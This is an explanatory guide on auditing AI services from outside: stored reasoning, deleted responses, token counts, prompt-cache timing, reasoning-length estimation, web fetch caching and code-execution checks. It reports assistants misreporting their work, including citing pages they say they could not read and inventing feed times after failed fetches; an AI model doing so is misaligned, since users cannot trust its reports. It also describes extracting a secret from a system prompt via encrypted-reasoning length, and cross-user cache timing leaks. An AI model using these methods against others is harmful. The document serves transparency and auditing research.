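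If the model doesn't return the number, it may never have chosen one, or the service may have left the reasoning out of the context. In 2025, OpenAI discarded reasoning from earlier turns even if the developer sent it back. On newer OpenAI models, developers can set `reasoning.context` to `all_turns` to include earlier reasoning or `current_turn` to leave it out, so they can also run the test by changing this setting and keeping the history the same.

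The cryptographer Matthew Green describes less controlled experiments with OpenAI's and Anthropic's encrypted reasoning in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a blog post from May 2026. Both services rejected every edit he made to the encrypted data but accepted unchanged old items, even in other sessions and accounts. This shows that the services could decrypt the items, but not that their contents reached the model.

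Usually the replayed item had no visible effect. In one case, GPT-5.5 produced a number from the reasoning in a session on a different account, although no one had asked for it in the new session. This is good evidence that a replayed item's contents can reach the model. OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his report, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications. In August, Green added that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack. Proposals such as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) would use cryptographic proofs to tie encrypted reasoning to its place in a particular conversation.

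A test of compaction needs more care about where the marker goes. According to OpenAI, the separate compaction endpoint returns all the user's messages in readable form, followed by one encrypted item. If the developer plants "Walnut Ferry" in a user message, the model can copy it from there. She can avoid this by putting it in a tool result instead, for example as the name of a booking, and checking that it doesn't appear in the readable part of the compacted history. If the model can then give the name only when she includes the encrypted item, that item carried the name.

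A failure is less informative, because compaction has to drop some details to save space. Our user's diet may still be there even though the booking name is missing.

### Asking for a deleted response

The deletion test is simpler than any test our user can run in ChatGPT. The developer stores a response that contains a marker, retrieves it by its ID, deletes it and tries to retrieve it again. She should also try to continue the conversation from the deleted response and ask for the marker, in case continuation uses a different copy. She should do this over a new connection, because OpenAI's WebSocket mode keeps recent responses in memory while the connection stays open.

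If a developer requests a record by its ID and the API returns it, OpenAI still has the record. The model plays no part in this retrieval, so lucky guesses and grading mistakes can't affect the result. An error shows only that the API no longer supplies the record under that ID.

OpenAI says it removes objects in the older Assistants API from its servers 30 days after the developer deletes them. A deleted response can also remain in the monitoring logs. OpenAI says it removes API inputs and outputs from these logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them.

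To test automatic expiry, the developer stores several responses without attaching them to a conversation, then tries to retrieve them after a month. According to one OpenAI guide, the company saves responses for 30 days by default, but according to another, it saves them for at least 30 days. A response that she can still retrieve on day 35 would be consistent with the second guide.

A Zero Data Retention customer can test OpenAI's promise to treat `store` as false even when a request sets it to true. She can send such a request and try to retrieve the response soon afterwards. If she can retrieve it, either OpenAI has not kept the promise for her project or she has configured the project wrongly.

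She also has to delete her own copies of any encrypted items. OpenAI may no longer have the stored response, but if it can still decrypt the items when her program sends them back, the reasoning from the deleted response could enter a new context.

### What do the extra input tokens contain?

Each API response includes the number of input tokens the request used. The developer can count the tokens in her message with a local program called a tokenizer and compare the two numbers. Suppose she sends a 1,200-token message and the API reports 9,650 input tokens. If that count is correct, the other 8,450 tokens must have come from something besides her message.

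She can trace some of them by changing one part of the request at a time. These numbers are invented.

| Request | Input tokens reported |
|---|---|
| Message, tool definitions and earlier turns | 9,650 |
| Message and earlier turns | 8,870 |
| Message only | 1,270 |

The tool definitions account for 780 tokens and the earlier turns for 7,600. The remaining 70 are probably formatting, such as markers that show where a message begins. If her own copy of the earlier turns contains only 6,900 tokens, 700 are still unexplained. They may be stored reasoning, but the count can't confirm this because it doesn't depend on what the tokens contain.

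OpenAI also provides an endpoint that counts the tokens in text, images, files and tools before a request runs. A developer can use it to predict her bill more accurately than with a local estimate. But the predicted and billed counts both come from OpenAI's software, so a match shows that OpenAI counts tokens consistently without independently verifying the count.

A developer can test part of the token count by adding a 500-token passage and checking whether the total rises by about 500. This tests only the text she can see. OpenAI doesn't show her the whole context, so she has to rely on its report for the total.

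The input total may also leave out hidden tokens. OpenAI's guide to caching describes a hidden system message that comes before the developer's own instructions and tools. The company excludes the hidden tokens from the cached token count it reports, but doesn't make clear whether the input total includes them. An example from OpenAI's 2025 guide suggests that it may not. The request "tell me a joke", which is about four tokens long, used 10 input tokens. That is probably too few extra tokens for hidden instructions, so either there were none or the total didn't include them.

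Green concluded from his experiments that neither GPT nor Claude models have a system prompt when a developer calls them through the API, although both would invent one if pressed. OpenAI's guide contradicts him about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI is in a better position to know. So a developer who can account for every reported token still can't rule out that the context contained something else.

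### Timing the prompt cache

Unlike token counts, response times come from the developer's own clock. They can reveal a form of temporary state called the prompt cache.

With prompt caching, the service keeps the model's intermediate results for the input, called the key-value cache, and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI stores these results instead of the original text, for no more than 24 hours, and says that caching doesn't change how the model generates its answer. But caching can cut the time before the first token appears by up to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*.

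*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used differences in response speed to test whether providers cached prompts and whether they shared the cache between users. If the cache is shared, a prompt can run faster because someone else sent it recently, so anyone who can guess the text can learn that somebody used it.

A developer with accounts in two separate organizations can test whether they share a cache. In each of 25 rounds, she generates two random prompts of 5,000 tokens and sends one of them several times from the first account. She then sends each prompt once from the second account, in random order, and measures the time to the first output token. If the accounts have separate caches, each prompt is equally likely to get the faster response.

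The previously sent prompt is faster in 20 of the 25 rounds. If the caches were separate, a result of 20 or more would occur only about once in 500 experiments, so she has good evidence that the accounts share a cache. She needs new prompts for every round because her second account may itself have put the old ones into the cache.

Before trusting a negative result, she should repeat the test within one account, where a repeated prompt ought to be faster. If she finds no difference there either, her measurements may be too noisy, or the prompt may be too short, since newer OpenAI models cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. OpenAI also keeps cached results on individual machines, so the second request may have missed them by reaching a different machine.

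Gu and colleagues found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches across users. OpenAI now says it doesn't share them between organizations. If so, the test across two organizations should no longer find a difference for OpenAI. Anyone with an account in each of two organizations can check this.

Sharing a cache can still expose information within one organization. Our developer's customers all reach OpenAI through her account, so one customer might be able to find out whether another has sent a particular text. OpenAI recommends giving each customer a separate cache key, partly to prevent this. The attacker would have to guess the text exactly from the beginning, which is feasible for a standard form but not for an unknown letter.

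OpenAI also reports the number of cached tokens with each response. This count is easier to use than response times, but it is a billing figure. OpenAI says that a request can qualify for the lower price even if the service neither reuses stored results nor responds faster. A developer who wants to know whether the service reused stored results should therefore look at both the timing and the reported count.

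### Can anyone estimate the hidden reasoning?

Hidden reasoning can make up most of what a developer pays for. Sun and colleagues measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models, so at least 96% of the output was hidden. The researchers couldn't see the reasoning, so these ratios presumably depend on OpenAI's token counts.

Sun and colleagues argue that developers need a way to audit these charges, and describe two ways a provider could inflate them. It could report tokens that the model never generated, or it could make the model generate useless ones. In the second case the reported number would be correct, so checking the count wouldn't reveal the problem. The paper describes what providers have an incentive to do, but doesn't show that they do it.

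To show how hard auditing would be, they trained small neural networks to predict the length of the reasoning. They used data from DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose visible reasoning let them check the predictions. Only 20% to 29% of the predictions were within 25% of the true length, depending on the type of question.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, tried a better predictor, called PALACE. It uses a small language model to assess the problem's difficulty from the prompt and answer, then estimate how many reasoning tokens the problem required. They also trained a separate program to recognise the type of question and choose a version of the predictor adapted to it.

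An estimate counted as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. The results below are for a version of PALACE built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The error in the total compares the sum of the estimates with the sum of the true lengths, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

| Type of question | Estimates within 33% | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
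| General | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medical | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

These estimates are too rough to check the charge for a single response. An estimate of 2,000 tokens would count as correct if the true number were 1,510 or 2,980, and about four in ten estimates for mathematics, coding and medicine were worse than that. PALACE is more useful for checking totals over many requests, where it should detect a provider that doubled all its counts, but an extra 5% could easily be smaller than the error.

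Wang and colleagues also tested a much simpler neural network that used only the lengths of the prompt and the answer. It was usually worse on individual responses, but its error in the total was between 1.3% and 2.2%, lower than PALACE's for all four types of question. The researchers suggest that it had memorized the typical lengths in each dataset. If so, the advantage could vanish on prompts unlike the training data. Still, a developer checking a monthly bill cares most about the total, which the simpler network estimated more accurately.

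PALACE also depends on the provider it is meant to check. Wang and colleagues require the provider to release examples that include the full reasoning, with some guarantee that its own model produced them. If a provider made the reasoning in those examples unnecessarily long, PALACE would learn to treat the extra length as normal. The tests used DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its outputs, so they don't show how accurate PALACE would be for a commercial model whose reasoning outsiders can't see.

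Our user couldn't use either method to find out what the service remembered about her. Both estimate the length of the reasoning, which is output, but a retrieved note is part of the input. A note might make the model reason for longer, but so might a difficult question. Even with an exact count, she couldn't distinguish "User is vegetarian" from another note of the same length.

The length of encrypted reasoning can reveal content if the tester arranges in advance for the length to depend on it. Green put a secret made of zeros and ones in an application's instructions and told the model not to reveal it. He then asked for a short calculation if a chosen digit was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the length of the encrypted reasoning and the response time differed. He used 80 trials to recover eight digits. A tester could in principle use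 this method to ask about a remembered detail, but it would answer only yes-or-no questions she had already thought of. She would also still need a control in which the model was never told the detail.

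## How can an outsider tell whether an assistant read a web page?

A website owner can compare an assistant's claims about a page with the site's server log, which the provider doesn't control. Testers of memory and stored API state have no such log.

Suppose our user in Leeds asks whether a restaurant opens on Mondays. The assistant says it does and links to the restaurant's site. It could have produced this answer in four ways.

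1. Live fetch: the fetcher requested the page from the restaurant's server while she waited.
2. Page cache: the provider had fetched the page earlier, perhaps for another customer, and reused its copy. (This is separate from the prompt cache.)
3. Search index: a search engine had visited the site earlier, and the assistant worked from the search engine's text, which may be only a title and a short extract.
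4. No reading: the model relied on its training or guessed.

Only a live fetch adds a line to the restaurant's server log while she waits. If the restaurant changed its hours last week to close on Mondays, a live fetch should return the new hours, but the other three could easily give the old ones.

### What a citation leaves open

A citation shows that the service connected a web address with the answer, but the model may never have read the page. RESONEO (2026), a consultancy that advises websites on search, examined more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers from July 2026. By its count, ChatGPT retrieved 58,000 addresses and cited 5,000 of them, but the model opened only 760 pages. It therefore opened at most about 15% of the pages it cited. For the rest, according to the consultancy, the model had a title, an address and about 200 characters of text. These numbers come from reverse engineering,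 so they are less certain than numbers from a server log.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that assistants can still cite sites that block AI crawlers because some systems take titles, addresses and extracts from a page of search results and never contact the cited site.

A service may cite a page it failed to read. Chen and colleagues asked four services about 90 popular homepages. xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, but in 46% of its answers it also said it couldn't read the page.

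A "searched the web" label doesn't prove that the assistant contacted the website, because a search can use stored pages. Search Engine Roundtable quotes an OpenAI help article on "offline web search", a setting for some ChatGPT workspaces that uses OpenAI's indexed and cached pages instead of a live search.

Turning search on doesn't guarantee that the assistant will use it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analysed about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models and found that 34% of Gemini's responses and 24% of GPT-4o's involved no explicit fetch of online content. These percentages don't show how often the models answered from training alone, because a service could use an index without recording an explicit fetch. Both products have also changed since the study.

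### One page, two codes

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty by running the websites themselves. They set up two sites with the same content. One was behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, with caching switched off. The other answered every request directly. The findings matched on both sites, so Cloudflare was not the source of the stored copies.

Each test used a new page, with a tag at the end of its address to identify the service under test. The page contained secret codes that the researchers computed from the page, each code's position and the version of the text. A code in an answer therefore showed which version of which page it came from. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, they tested the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, free accounts in ten consumer apps and, with fewer tests, Google's API. They ran most conditions at least three times.

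The restaurant's owner could copy the method. He creates a page that no other page links to, with the codes "Copper Lantern" near the top and "Tidal Orchard" near the bottom. At noon he gives an assistant the address and asks for the first code. His log shows a request, and the assistant answers correctly. Ten minutes later, in a new chat, he asks for the second code.

If the assistant answers with the second code, "Tidal Orchard", and the log shows no new request, the service must have kept text from the first visit. The assistant can't have repeated the code from its first answer, which didn't include it.

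He still can't see what the service kept. It might be the original page, a simplified version or separate passages.

### Copies shared between customers

Chen and colleagues then asked for the second code from a different account. The table shows whether the services answered correctly without a new request.

| Service | Same account asks again | Different account asks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs | Always | Always |
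| Gemini API | Never | Not tested |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini app | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Grok app | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI apps | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

An API's behavior doesn't reliably predict the behavior of the same company's app. xAI's API shared pages every time, but its Grok app did so only sometimes. Google's API fetched the page again for every question, while the Gemini app reused it within one account. The app results also come from very few trials. A service that shared pages only 40% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of sharing them in all of three trials.

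If accounts share stored copies of web pages, an assistant may answer a question from a second account using the copy it fetched for the first, without fetching the page again. Each independent control therefore needs its own URL.

One request in a website's log can represent many readers. If a hundred people in Leeds ask an assistant about a restaurant's menu within half an hour, the restaurant's log might show one visit from OpenAI.

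Sharing pages between customers would be a privacy problem if one customer could receive a page personalized for another. Chen and colleagues tested this with links such as those in marketing emails, where part of the address identifies the recipient. They found no leaks. OpenAI and xAI treated each customer's link as a separate page. Anthropic removed some identifying parts before fetching, so everyone received the same generic page. It treated links with other identifying parts as separate pages. The tests covered only the APIs and only information in the address, not pages personalized by cookies.

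### How old can a copy be?

Chen and colleagues tested how old the copies were by changing a page after the first question and asking about it again later. OpenAI's answers began to reflect the change after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could still be outdated a day or more later.

Websites can use an instruction called Cache-Control to state how long others may reuse a page. The researchers tried 19 settings, including `no-store`, which tells caches not to keep the page at all. None changed the behaviour of OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic also ignored `no-store` until 15 October, but from 17 October it fetched such pages again for every question. A test finished a week earlier would have been out of date by the time it was published.

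The researchers also found a way to estimate the age of copies of pages they didn't own. They chose eight public counters that only go up, such as the number of the latest block on Ethereum, a blockchain that adds one about every 12 seconds. If an assistant is asked at 10:15 and gives a number the counter reached at 9:15, the answer is about an hour old. They asked each service for all eight values every 45 minutes for about three days.

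| Service | Typical delay on most counters |
|---|---|
| Google | Almost none |
| OpenAI | About 1 hour |
| xAI | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | About 11 hours |

Anthropic often answered a question about a counter run by NIST, the US standards institute, from a cached copy more than ten days old, even though the site sends `no-store`, which tells caches not to keep a copy.

Ordinary pages are harder to date. For the 90 homepages, the researchers asked each service to quote some frequently changing text. They asked once with the normal address and once with a random tag added to the end, which made the services fetch the page again. If only the answer for the tagged address matched the current page, they counted the answer for the normal address as stale. They also counted the cases where only the answer for the normal address matched, because these show how often answers fail to match for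 reasons other than staleness.

Anthropic had 20 stale answers and 3 reverse cases, a difference that chance would rarely produce. xAI had 12 and 4, OpenAI 10 and 9, and Google 17 and 13, but these results were inconclusive. The researchers could check Anthropic's result because its API reports when it fetched each page. About 76% of the answers they had called stale did come from old copies, but the method found only half of the answers that came from old copies.

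Our user could try the same comparison by adding a tag such as "?test=4821" to the restaurant's web address. If the two answers differ once, she should repeat the test several times, with a new tag each time, before concluding that a stored copy caused the difference.

Services can also store failures. Chen and colleagues made a page return an error, repaired it, and asked again. Anthropic's service did not request the page again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and kept reporting that the page was broken. OpenAI's service made no new request for about 25 minutes. It then fetched the repaired page, but in 70% of those trials its answer still quoted the old error. xAI's service quickly detected repairs after two kinds of error, but not after a "page not found" error.

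If a restaurant owner asks the assistant about his test page before he has published it, the page's address may be unusable for the test for the rest of the day. He should start again with a new one.

### Pages that are fetched but not read

Even after the server has sent a page, its text may not reach the model.

OpenAI's fetcher downloaded all eight file formats in the study but read only four: HTML, plain text, JSON and PDF. For Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files, it reported an unsupported content type. Whether it read a file depended on the label the server attached. When the researchers sent the same text under five labels, it read the text under two and rejected it under three. Anthropic and xAI read all eight formats.

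None of the three services read text that a page adds with JavaScript, which runs in the visitor's browser. If a booking widget adds the restaurant's opening hours this way, our user sees them in her browser, but the assistant may not. The services also missed text in JSON-LD blocks, which describe a page's content for search engines and appear on about 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked.

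*Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (Borysenko, 2026) found that the programming assistants Aider and OpenCode fetch pages with a full browser. They can probably read text that JavaScript adds, although the test page had none.

xAI read only the first half megabyte of a page. On pages of 1 MB and 2 MB, it returned the codes near the top and missed all those further down, although the server had sent the whole page. A tester with one code at the bottom of a long page would wrongly conclude that xAI had read nothing. She should put codes at several depths, in ordinary HTML.

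OpenAI's tool also sometimes fetched a new version of a page but answered from the old one. This happened in about 60% of follow-up questions after a page had changed or recovered from an error. The outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones and took less time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool answers from its stored copy while the fetch refreshes that copy for the next question. They can't confirm this from outside, but the timing fits, since their server received one request about three seconds into each question whether the answer was outdated or updated.

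For a 2 KB page, the input token count doesn't show whether the assistant read the page, because a failed fetch used about as many tokens as a successful one. On long pages, the count is informative for Anthropic, whose basic fetch tool used about 760,000 tokens on a 2 MB page. It is less useful for OpenAI, whose count levelled off as pages got longer even though the model still returned every code.

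### When the tool's report and the log disagree

The API tools sometimes report whether a fetch succeeded, so Chen and colleagues could compare those reports with their log. In nine calls, Google's tool downloaded the whole page but reported an error, and the model said it couldn't access the page. The tool also reported an error for example.com, a public page that any working fetcher should read. The researchers therefore left Google out of most tests on their own sites.

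An assistant can answer as if it had read a page even when the fetch failed. One of the public counters was the time of the latest update to an earthquake feed run by the US Geological Survey. Google's tool returned an error every time, but the model still gave update times. These matched the time of the question, except that the year was two to four years too early. The feed had never contained these times, so the model had probably made them up.

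Anthropic's reports were more accurate. The fetch times its API gave for the counters matched the researchers' records to within about a minute. A developer can therefore use those times as fairly good evidence of a copy's age, but our user doesn't see them in the Claude app.

### Whose request is it?

Each request normally includes a User-Agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting program. In all three of Borysenko's trials of each product, the name was "ChatGPT-User" for ChatGPT, "Claude-User" for Claude and just "Google" for Gemini.

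Some assistants sent the name of a general-purpose tool instead of their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sent "axios/1.8.4", the name of a software library. Two other programming assistants, Cline and Junie, sent "curl/8.4.0", the name of a common download program. A site owner who finds either name in the log can't tell which product sent the request or whether an AI was involved.

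xAI's fetcher is even harder to recognise because it presents itself as an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser on a Mac. Chen and colleagues logged 8,286 requests from 7,774 internet addresses on about 1,260 networks, many of them belonging to home or mobile internet providers. xAI sent a median of six requests per question, while OpenAI and Anthropic sent one. The restaurant's owner might take one xAI question for six customers looking at his menu.

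Company documentation doesn't always give the user-agent name an assistant uses to fetch pages. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that Meta's assistant used "FacebookExternalHit" or "Meta-ExternalAgent" instead of the documented "Meta-ExternalFetcher".

Anyone can also forge a User-Agent. A stranger could copy the restaurant's whole site under the name "ChatGPT-User", and the owner would blame OpenAI. The owner can check whether the request came from a network the company uses, but a request for a private URL is better evidence. Search Engine World, a trade site, gave each of twelve assistants its own private URL and read the server logs. A stranger with a forged name is very unlikely to request a URL that only the tester and the assistant know. The tester must also keep the URL out of messaging apps, which may fetch it to create a preview.

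An outsider can't reliably identify a visitor by whether it requests `robots.txt`, the file that lists the pages automated visitors may fetch. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that ChatGPT's fetcher requested this file first and obeyed it when the researchers prompted the assistant. By autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues saw no such requests from ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI says that the rules may not apply to fetches that a person initiates. In Chen and colleagues' API tests, only Anthropic's fetcher requested the file, so one question to Claude can add two lines to a log, one for `robots.txt` and one for the page.

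### A different marker for every visitor

An assistant that uses a search index may answer from a copy of the page fetched weeks before the question, so the site owner can't identify that visit by looking for a request made when the question was asked. Seiden and colleagues solved this problem by giving every visitor a different version of the page and checking which version appeared in the chatbots' answers.

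Researchers built 20 websites for invented people and companies, such as an artist and an energy drink brand. The server filled ten blanks on each site with markers that varied by visitor, so one visitor might read that the artist was born in Larrymouth and another that she was born elsewhere. They treated each combination of User-Agent and network as a separate visitor. After two months, they gave 22 chatbots a name and short description from each site and asked them to search the web for details.

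Eighteen chatbots returned usable markers. The table shows some of the results from the first round.

| Chatbot | Visitor whose markers it returned | Sites matched, out of 20 | Markers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Brave's search crawler | 20 | 88 |
| Qwen | Google's search crawler | 20 | 103 |
| Grok | A visitor presenting itself as Chrome | 19 | 129 |
| Copilot | Bing's search crawler | 17 | 57 |
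| Perplexity | Perplexity's own crawler | 17 | 110 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's search crawler | 11 | 68 |
| Llama | Meta's indexing crawler | 1 | 9 |

These numbers aren't accuracy rates, because outsiders don't know every chatbot's true sources and so nobody can calculate how often the method is wrong. ChatGPT's lower number may mean only that it found fewer of the sites or left more details out of its answers. But the researchers matched ten User-Agents that companies had publicly linked to their own products, which suggests that the method works.

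The researchers discarded 40% of the 2,325 possible matches in the first round: 618 were numbers, 207 were markers that more than one visitor had received, 102 were parts of longer markers, and one was a single match that stood alone. The rule against single matches therefore made almost no difference in that round.

The researchers also checked whether visitors had used forged names. Every visitor identified as Googlebot whose markers came back had used Google's own network. Brave doesn't publish its networks, so the researchers looked up their own test sites on Brave's search engine. The extracts contained markers they had given to visitors from the same network as the supposed Brave crawler.

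Answers from Kimi, Moonshot AI's chatbot, contained markers served to Google's crawler and to visitors with 21 browser-like User-Agents. Each of the 21 matched on only one site, but with at least four markers, so accidental matches are very unlikely. The researchers infer that Kimi rotates through a list of User-Agents, possibly to avoid detection.

The form of the question also seems to matter. In the first round, neither ChatGPT nor Claude returned any markers that the sites had given to "ChatGPT-User" or "Claude-User". Chen and colleagues saw these fetchers when they supplied an exact address. A name and description probably lead these assistants to a search index, while an address prompts a fetch. A test with a pasted link may therefore not show what the assistant does when our user asks about "that Thai place near the station".

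### What remains after a site goes offline?

Seiden and colleagues next took ten of the sites offline. Two weeks later, ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity could all still return markers from them. A live fetch can't retrieve a page from an offline server, so the text must have come from a stored copy. Either the assistant's provider or a search engine could have held that copy.

On the other ten sites, the researchers used a `robots.txt` file to ask all automated visitors to stay away. Twelve of the 18 chatbots continued to return content in both the offline and `robots.txt` tests. This doesn't show that they broke the rules, because the rules cover only fetching pages, and the chatbots may have used copies saved earlier. The study didn't include sites that had blocked visitors from the start.

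Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's assistant, stopped returning content in both tests. Seiden and colleagues take this as evidence that it respects such signals. It might also fetch pages live and keep no copies, so it would have nothing to return when a site was offline or closed to it.

The study has other limits. The researchers asked all their questions from one US university, and all 20 sites were new and obscure. Four chatbots, including DeepSeek, returned no markers, which may mean only that their searches didn't find the sites.

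Returning visitors received the same marker on every visit, so a marker in an answer shows which visitor supplied the text but not on which visit. A tester can fix this by changing the marker on every request. If the server gives "Copper Lantern" to a request at noon and "Velvet Harbour" to one at 12:40, the marker in the answer shows which visit supplied the text. This would also reveal cases where OpenAI fetched a new version but answered from an old one.

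### Combining the log with the answer

The restaurant's owner should match requests by private address instead of User-Agent, put the code in ordinary HTML near the top of the page, and change the code for every request. An answer that contains a code from an earlier request came from a stored copy, even if a new request appears in the log. In the table below, a correct code is one that the server gave out for this page, and the log column refers to the time of the question.

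| Request in the log? | Correct code in the answer? | What this supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The service fetched the page, and text from the page reached the model. | An older code means that the model used an earlier copy. |
| Yes | No | Someone requested the page, but there is no evidence that the model saw the text. | The service may have rejected the format, cut off the page or failed to read a script. The model may have left the code out. If the owner matched the request by name alone, the User-Agent may be forged. |
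| No | Yes | The service had the text already, from its own page cache or a search index. | Another company's cache may have answered the request before it reached the server, or the tester may have revealed the code. |
| No | No | There is no evidence that the service read the page. Any details in the answer may come from training or guesswork. | The service may be remembering an earlier failure, or it may have a copy that this question didn't bring out. |

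## How can an outsider tell whether code or another tool ran?

A website owner can check the site's log for an assistant's visit, but an assistant's code usually runs on the provider's computers, whose logs outsiders can't see. A tester can instead give the model a task it can't complete without running a program.

### From the model's code to the answer

Suppose our user in Leeds uploads a year of restaurant receipts and asks what she spent. The model writes a short program, and the service runs it in a container, an isolated computing environment with its own files and memory. The program's output goes into the context, and the model uses it to write its answer. Any files the program saved stay in the container until it expires, so the model can use them to answer later questions.

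The model can also write a plausible total without running code. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude normally answers simple arithmetic this way, and a developer who wants code to run for a borderline request should ask for it explicitly.

The APIs show developers some of these steps. OpenAI's response includes an item for each code call, with the ID of the container that ran it, according to its *Code Interpreter* documentation. The program's output appears only if it is listed in the request's `include` field, as a developer pointed out on GitHub (2025). Anthropic returns each command followed by its output, any error messages and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. Google returns the code and its result as separate steps. It stops any program after 30 seconds and lets the model rewrite failing code up to five times. A consumer app may show the user less.

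### The hash challenge

A hash function turns any input into a short, fixed-length value that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one character of the input changes the whole result, and nobody knows a way to predict the new one without doing the calculation.

The tester generates a fresh random string, such as "k7Qx2mVw94Tb", and asks the assistant to hash it, hash the result, and continue until it has done this a million times:

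h₁ = SHA-256(string), then hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁), up to h₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀

An ordinary computer can apply SHA-256 a million times in a row, hashing each result to get the next, in about a second. A model can't do this by writing out the steps, because each hash takes 64 rounds of arithmetic, so it would have to work through 64 million rounds in order. The chance of guessing the final value is about one in 10⁷⁷. A single hash would be a weaker test, because a reasoning model might conceivably work through one, and the hashes of common words are widely available online.

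The remaining risk is that the tester makes a mistake. The most obvious one is leaking the correct value into the chat, which she can prevent by calculating it only after the assistant has replied. She should also run the challenge with the code tool switched off. A correct answer in that case would mean that the assistant has another way to run code.

The instructions must specify whether each step hashes the 32 raw bytes of the previous result or its 64-character hexadecimal form, because the two give different answers. If the assistant's answer is wrong, the tester can compare it with the result for the other form and with the results after 999,999 and 1,000,001 steps. A match shows that a program ran and the model misread the task. If nothing matches, the model may have made up the 64 characters, or its program may have had a different bug.

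A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the assistant lacks a code tool, because it may have had one and not used it. OpenAI says its models recognize the tool by the name "python tool", so that is the clearest name to use in the request. A developer can also set the API to require a tool call.

### What a correct hash leaves open

A correct value shows that something ran the calculation for this request, but not where it ran. If a developer has also given Claude a tool that runs code on her own machine, the calculation may have happened there. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes picks the wrong tool in this situation, or behaves as if the two environments shared files.

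It also doesn't prove that the code on the screen produced the value. If the tester runs that code and gets a different value, the assistant got its answer some other way. If she gets the same value, the displayed code could have produced it, but the service may have run an earlier version and displayed a tidier one.

She can narrow this gap by asking for a program that reads its own source file and hashes that text together with the random string. If she hashes the displayed text with the same string and gets the same value, then some program hashed exactly that text, though it could have been a different program from the one displayed.

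The test also can't show that nothing else ran. A request that appears to involve only a search may also run code, because Anthropic's current web search and fetch tools use code to filter results before they reach the context. The API sets this up automatically, even if the developer never added the code tool.

Finally, the challenge tests only the request that contains it. If the assistant passes at noon, our user knows that it can run code, but not whether it did so an hour earlier when it added up her receipts. She would do better to check that total directly.

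### Does the container keep its files?

A programming example in Anthropic's guide can serve as a simple persistence test. The first request asks Claude to save a random number in a file. The second sends the container's ID, but not the first conversation, and asks for the square of the number. If the answer is right, the number must have come from the container, since the second request's text doesn't contain it, unless the model guessed a popular number such as 42.

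A stronger version uses a file that nobody could guess and that never enters the context. The tester asks the assistant to write a program that takes 32 bytes from the operating system's random source, saves them in a file and prints nothing. She then checks three things:

- The program generated the bytes itself. If the model typed them into the code, they are in the conversation.
- The code doesn't set a fixed seed, the starting value from which some random generators work. Anyone who reruns code with a fixed seed gets the same "random" bytes.
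- The output is empty.

At each later stage, she asks for the hash of the file's contents with a new word added to the end, such as "heron" the first time and "gravel" the second. The assistant can't copy an earlier answer, because each word gives a different hash. She downloads the file and calculates the correct hashes on her own computer. OpenAI lets developers download files directly from the container. With Anthropic, she can ask Claude to copy the file to its output directory, but she should wait until the last question before the expiry test. A file exported that way gets its own ID in Anthropic's file storage. Files there remain until someone deletes them, according to *Code Execution Tool*, a guide from Agno, a company that makes software for building agents. Claude might then find the copy instead of the original.

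The table shows whether the assistant should still be able to read the file, according to the two companies' guides.

| When the tester asks | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Later in the same conversation | Yes, within 20 minutes of the container's last use | Yes, if the request includes the container's ID |
| In a new conversation, with the container's ID | Yes, within 20 minutes of its last use | Yes, within 30 days of its creation |
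| In a new conversation, without the ID | No | No |
| After expiry, with the ID | No, the request fails | No, the request fails |

If the correct hash appears in the third row, the service reused a container across conversations, even though its guide implies that it won't. A tester in ChatGPT or Claude can't enter a container ID, so she can only ask later in the same chat, in a new chat, and after a wait.

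A tester waiting for a container to expire can easily get the timing wrong. OpenAI's containers expire after 20 minutes of inactivity, and every operation restarts that period, even a request to check whether the container still exists, so the tester has to leave it alone for the full 20 minutes. Anthropic's responses include an `expires_at` time that is much earlier than the real limit of 30 days, so a tester who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the container had outlived its deadline.

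A correct hash after the real deadline would show that the provider still had the file. OpenAI says it discards an expired container's data and can't recover it, but an error wouldn't confirm that the data is gone, just as it wouldn't for a deleted response. A correct hash before the deadline doesn't show that the container ran the whole time, because Anthropic, for example, saves a container's state after about five minutes without activity and restores it when the next request arrives.

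Containers may also disappear early. The title of a January 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum describes one expiring less than a minute after it was last active. A tester should ask for a hash of the file immediately after creating it, to be able to tell a lost file from one that never existed.

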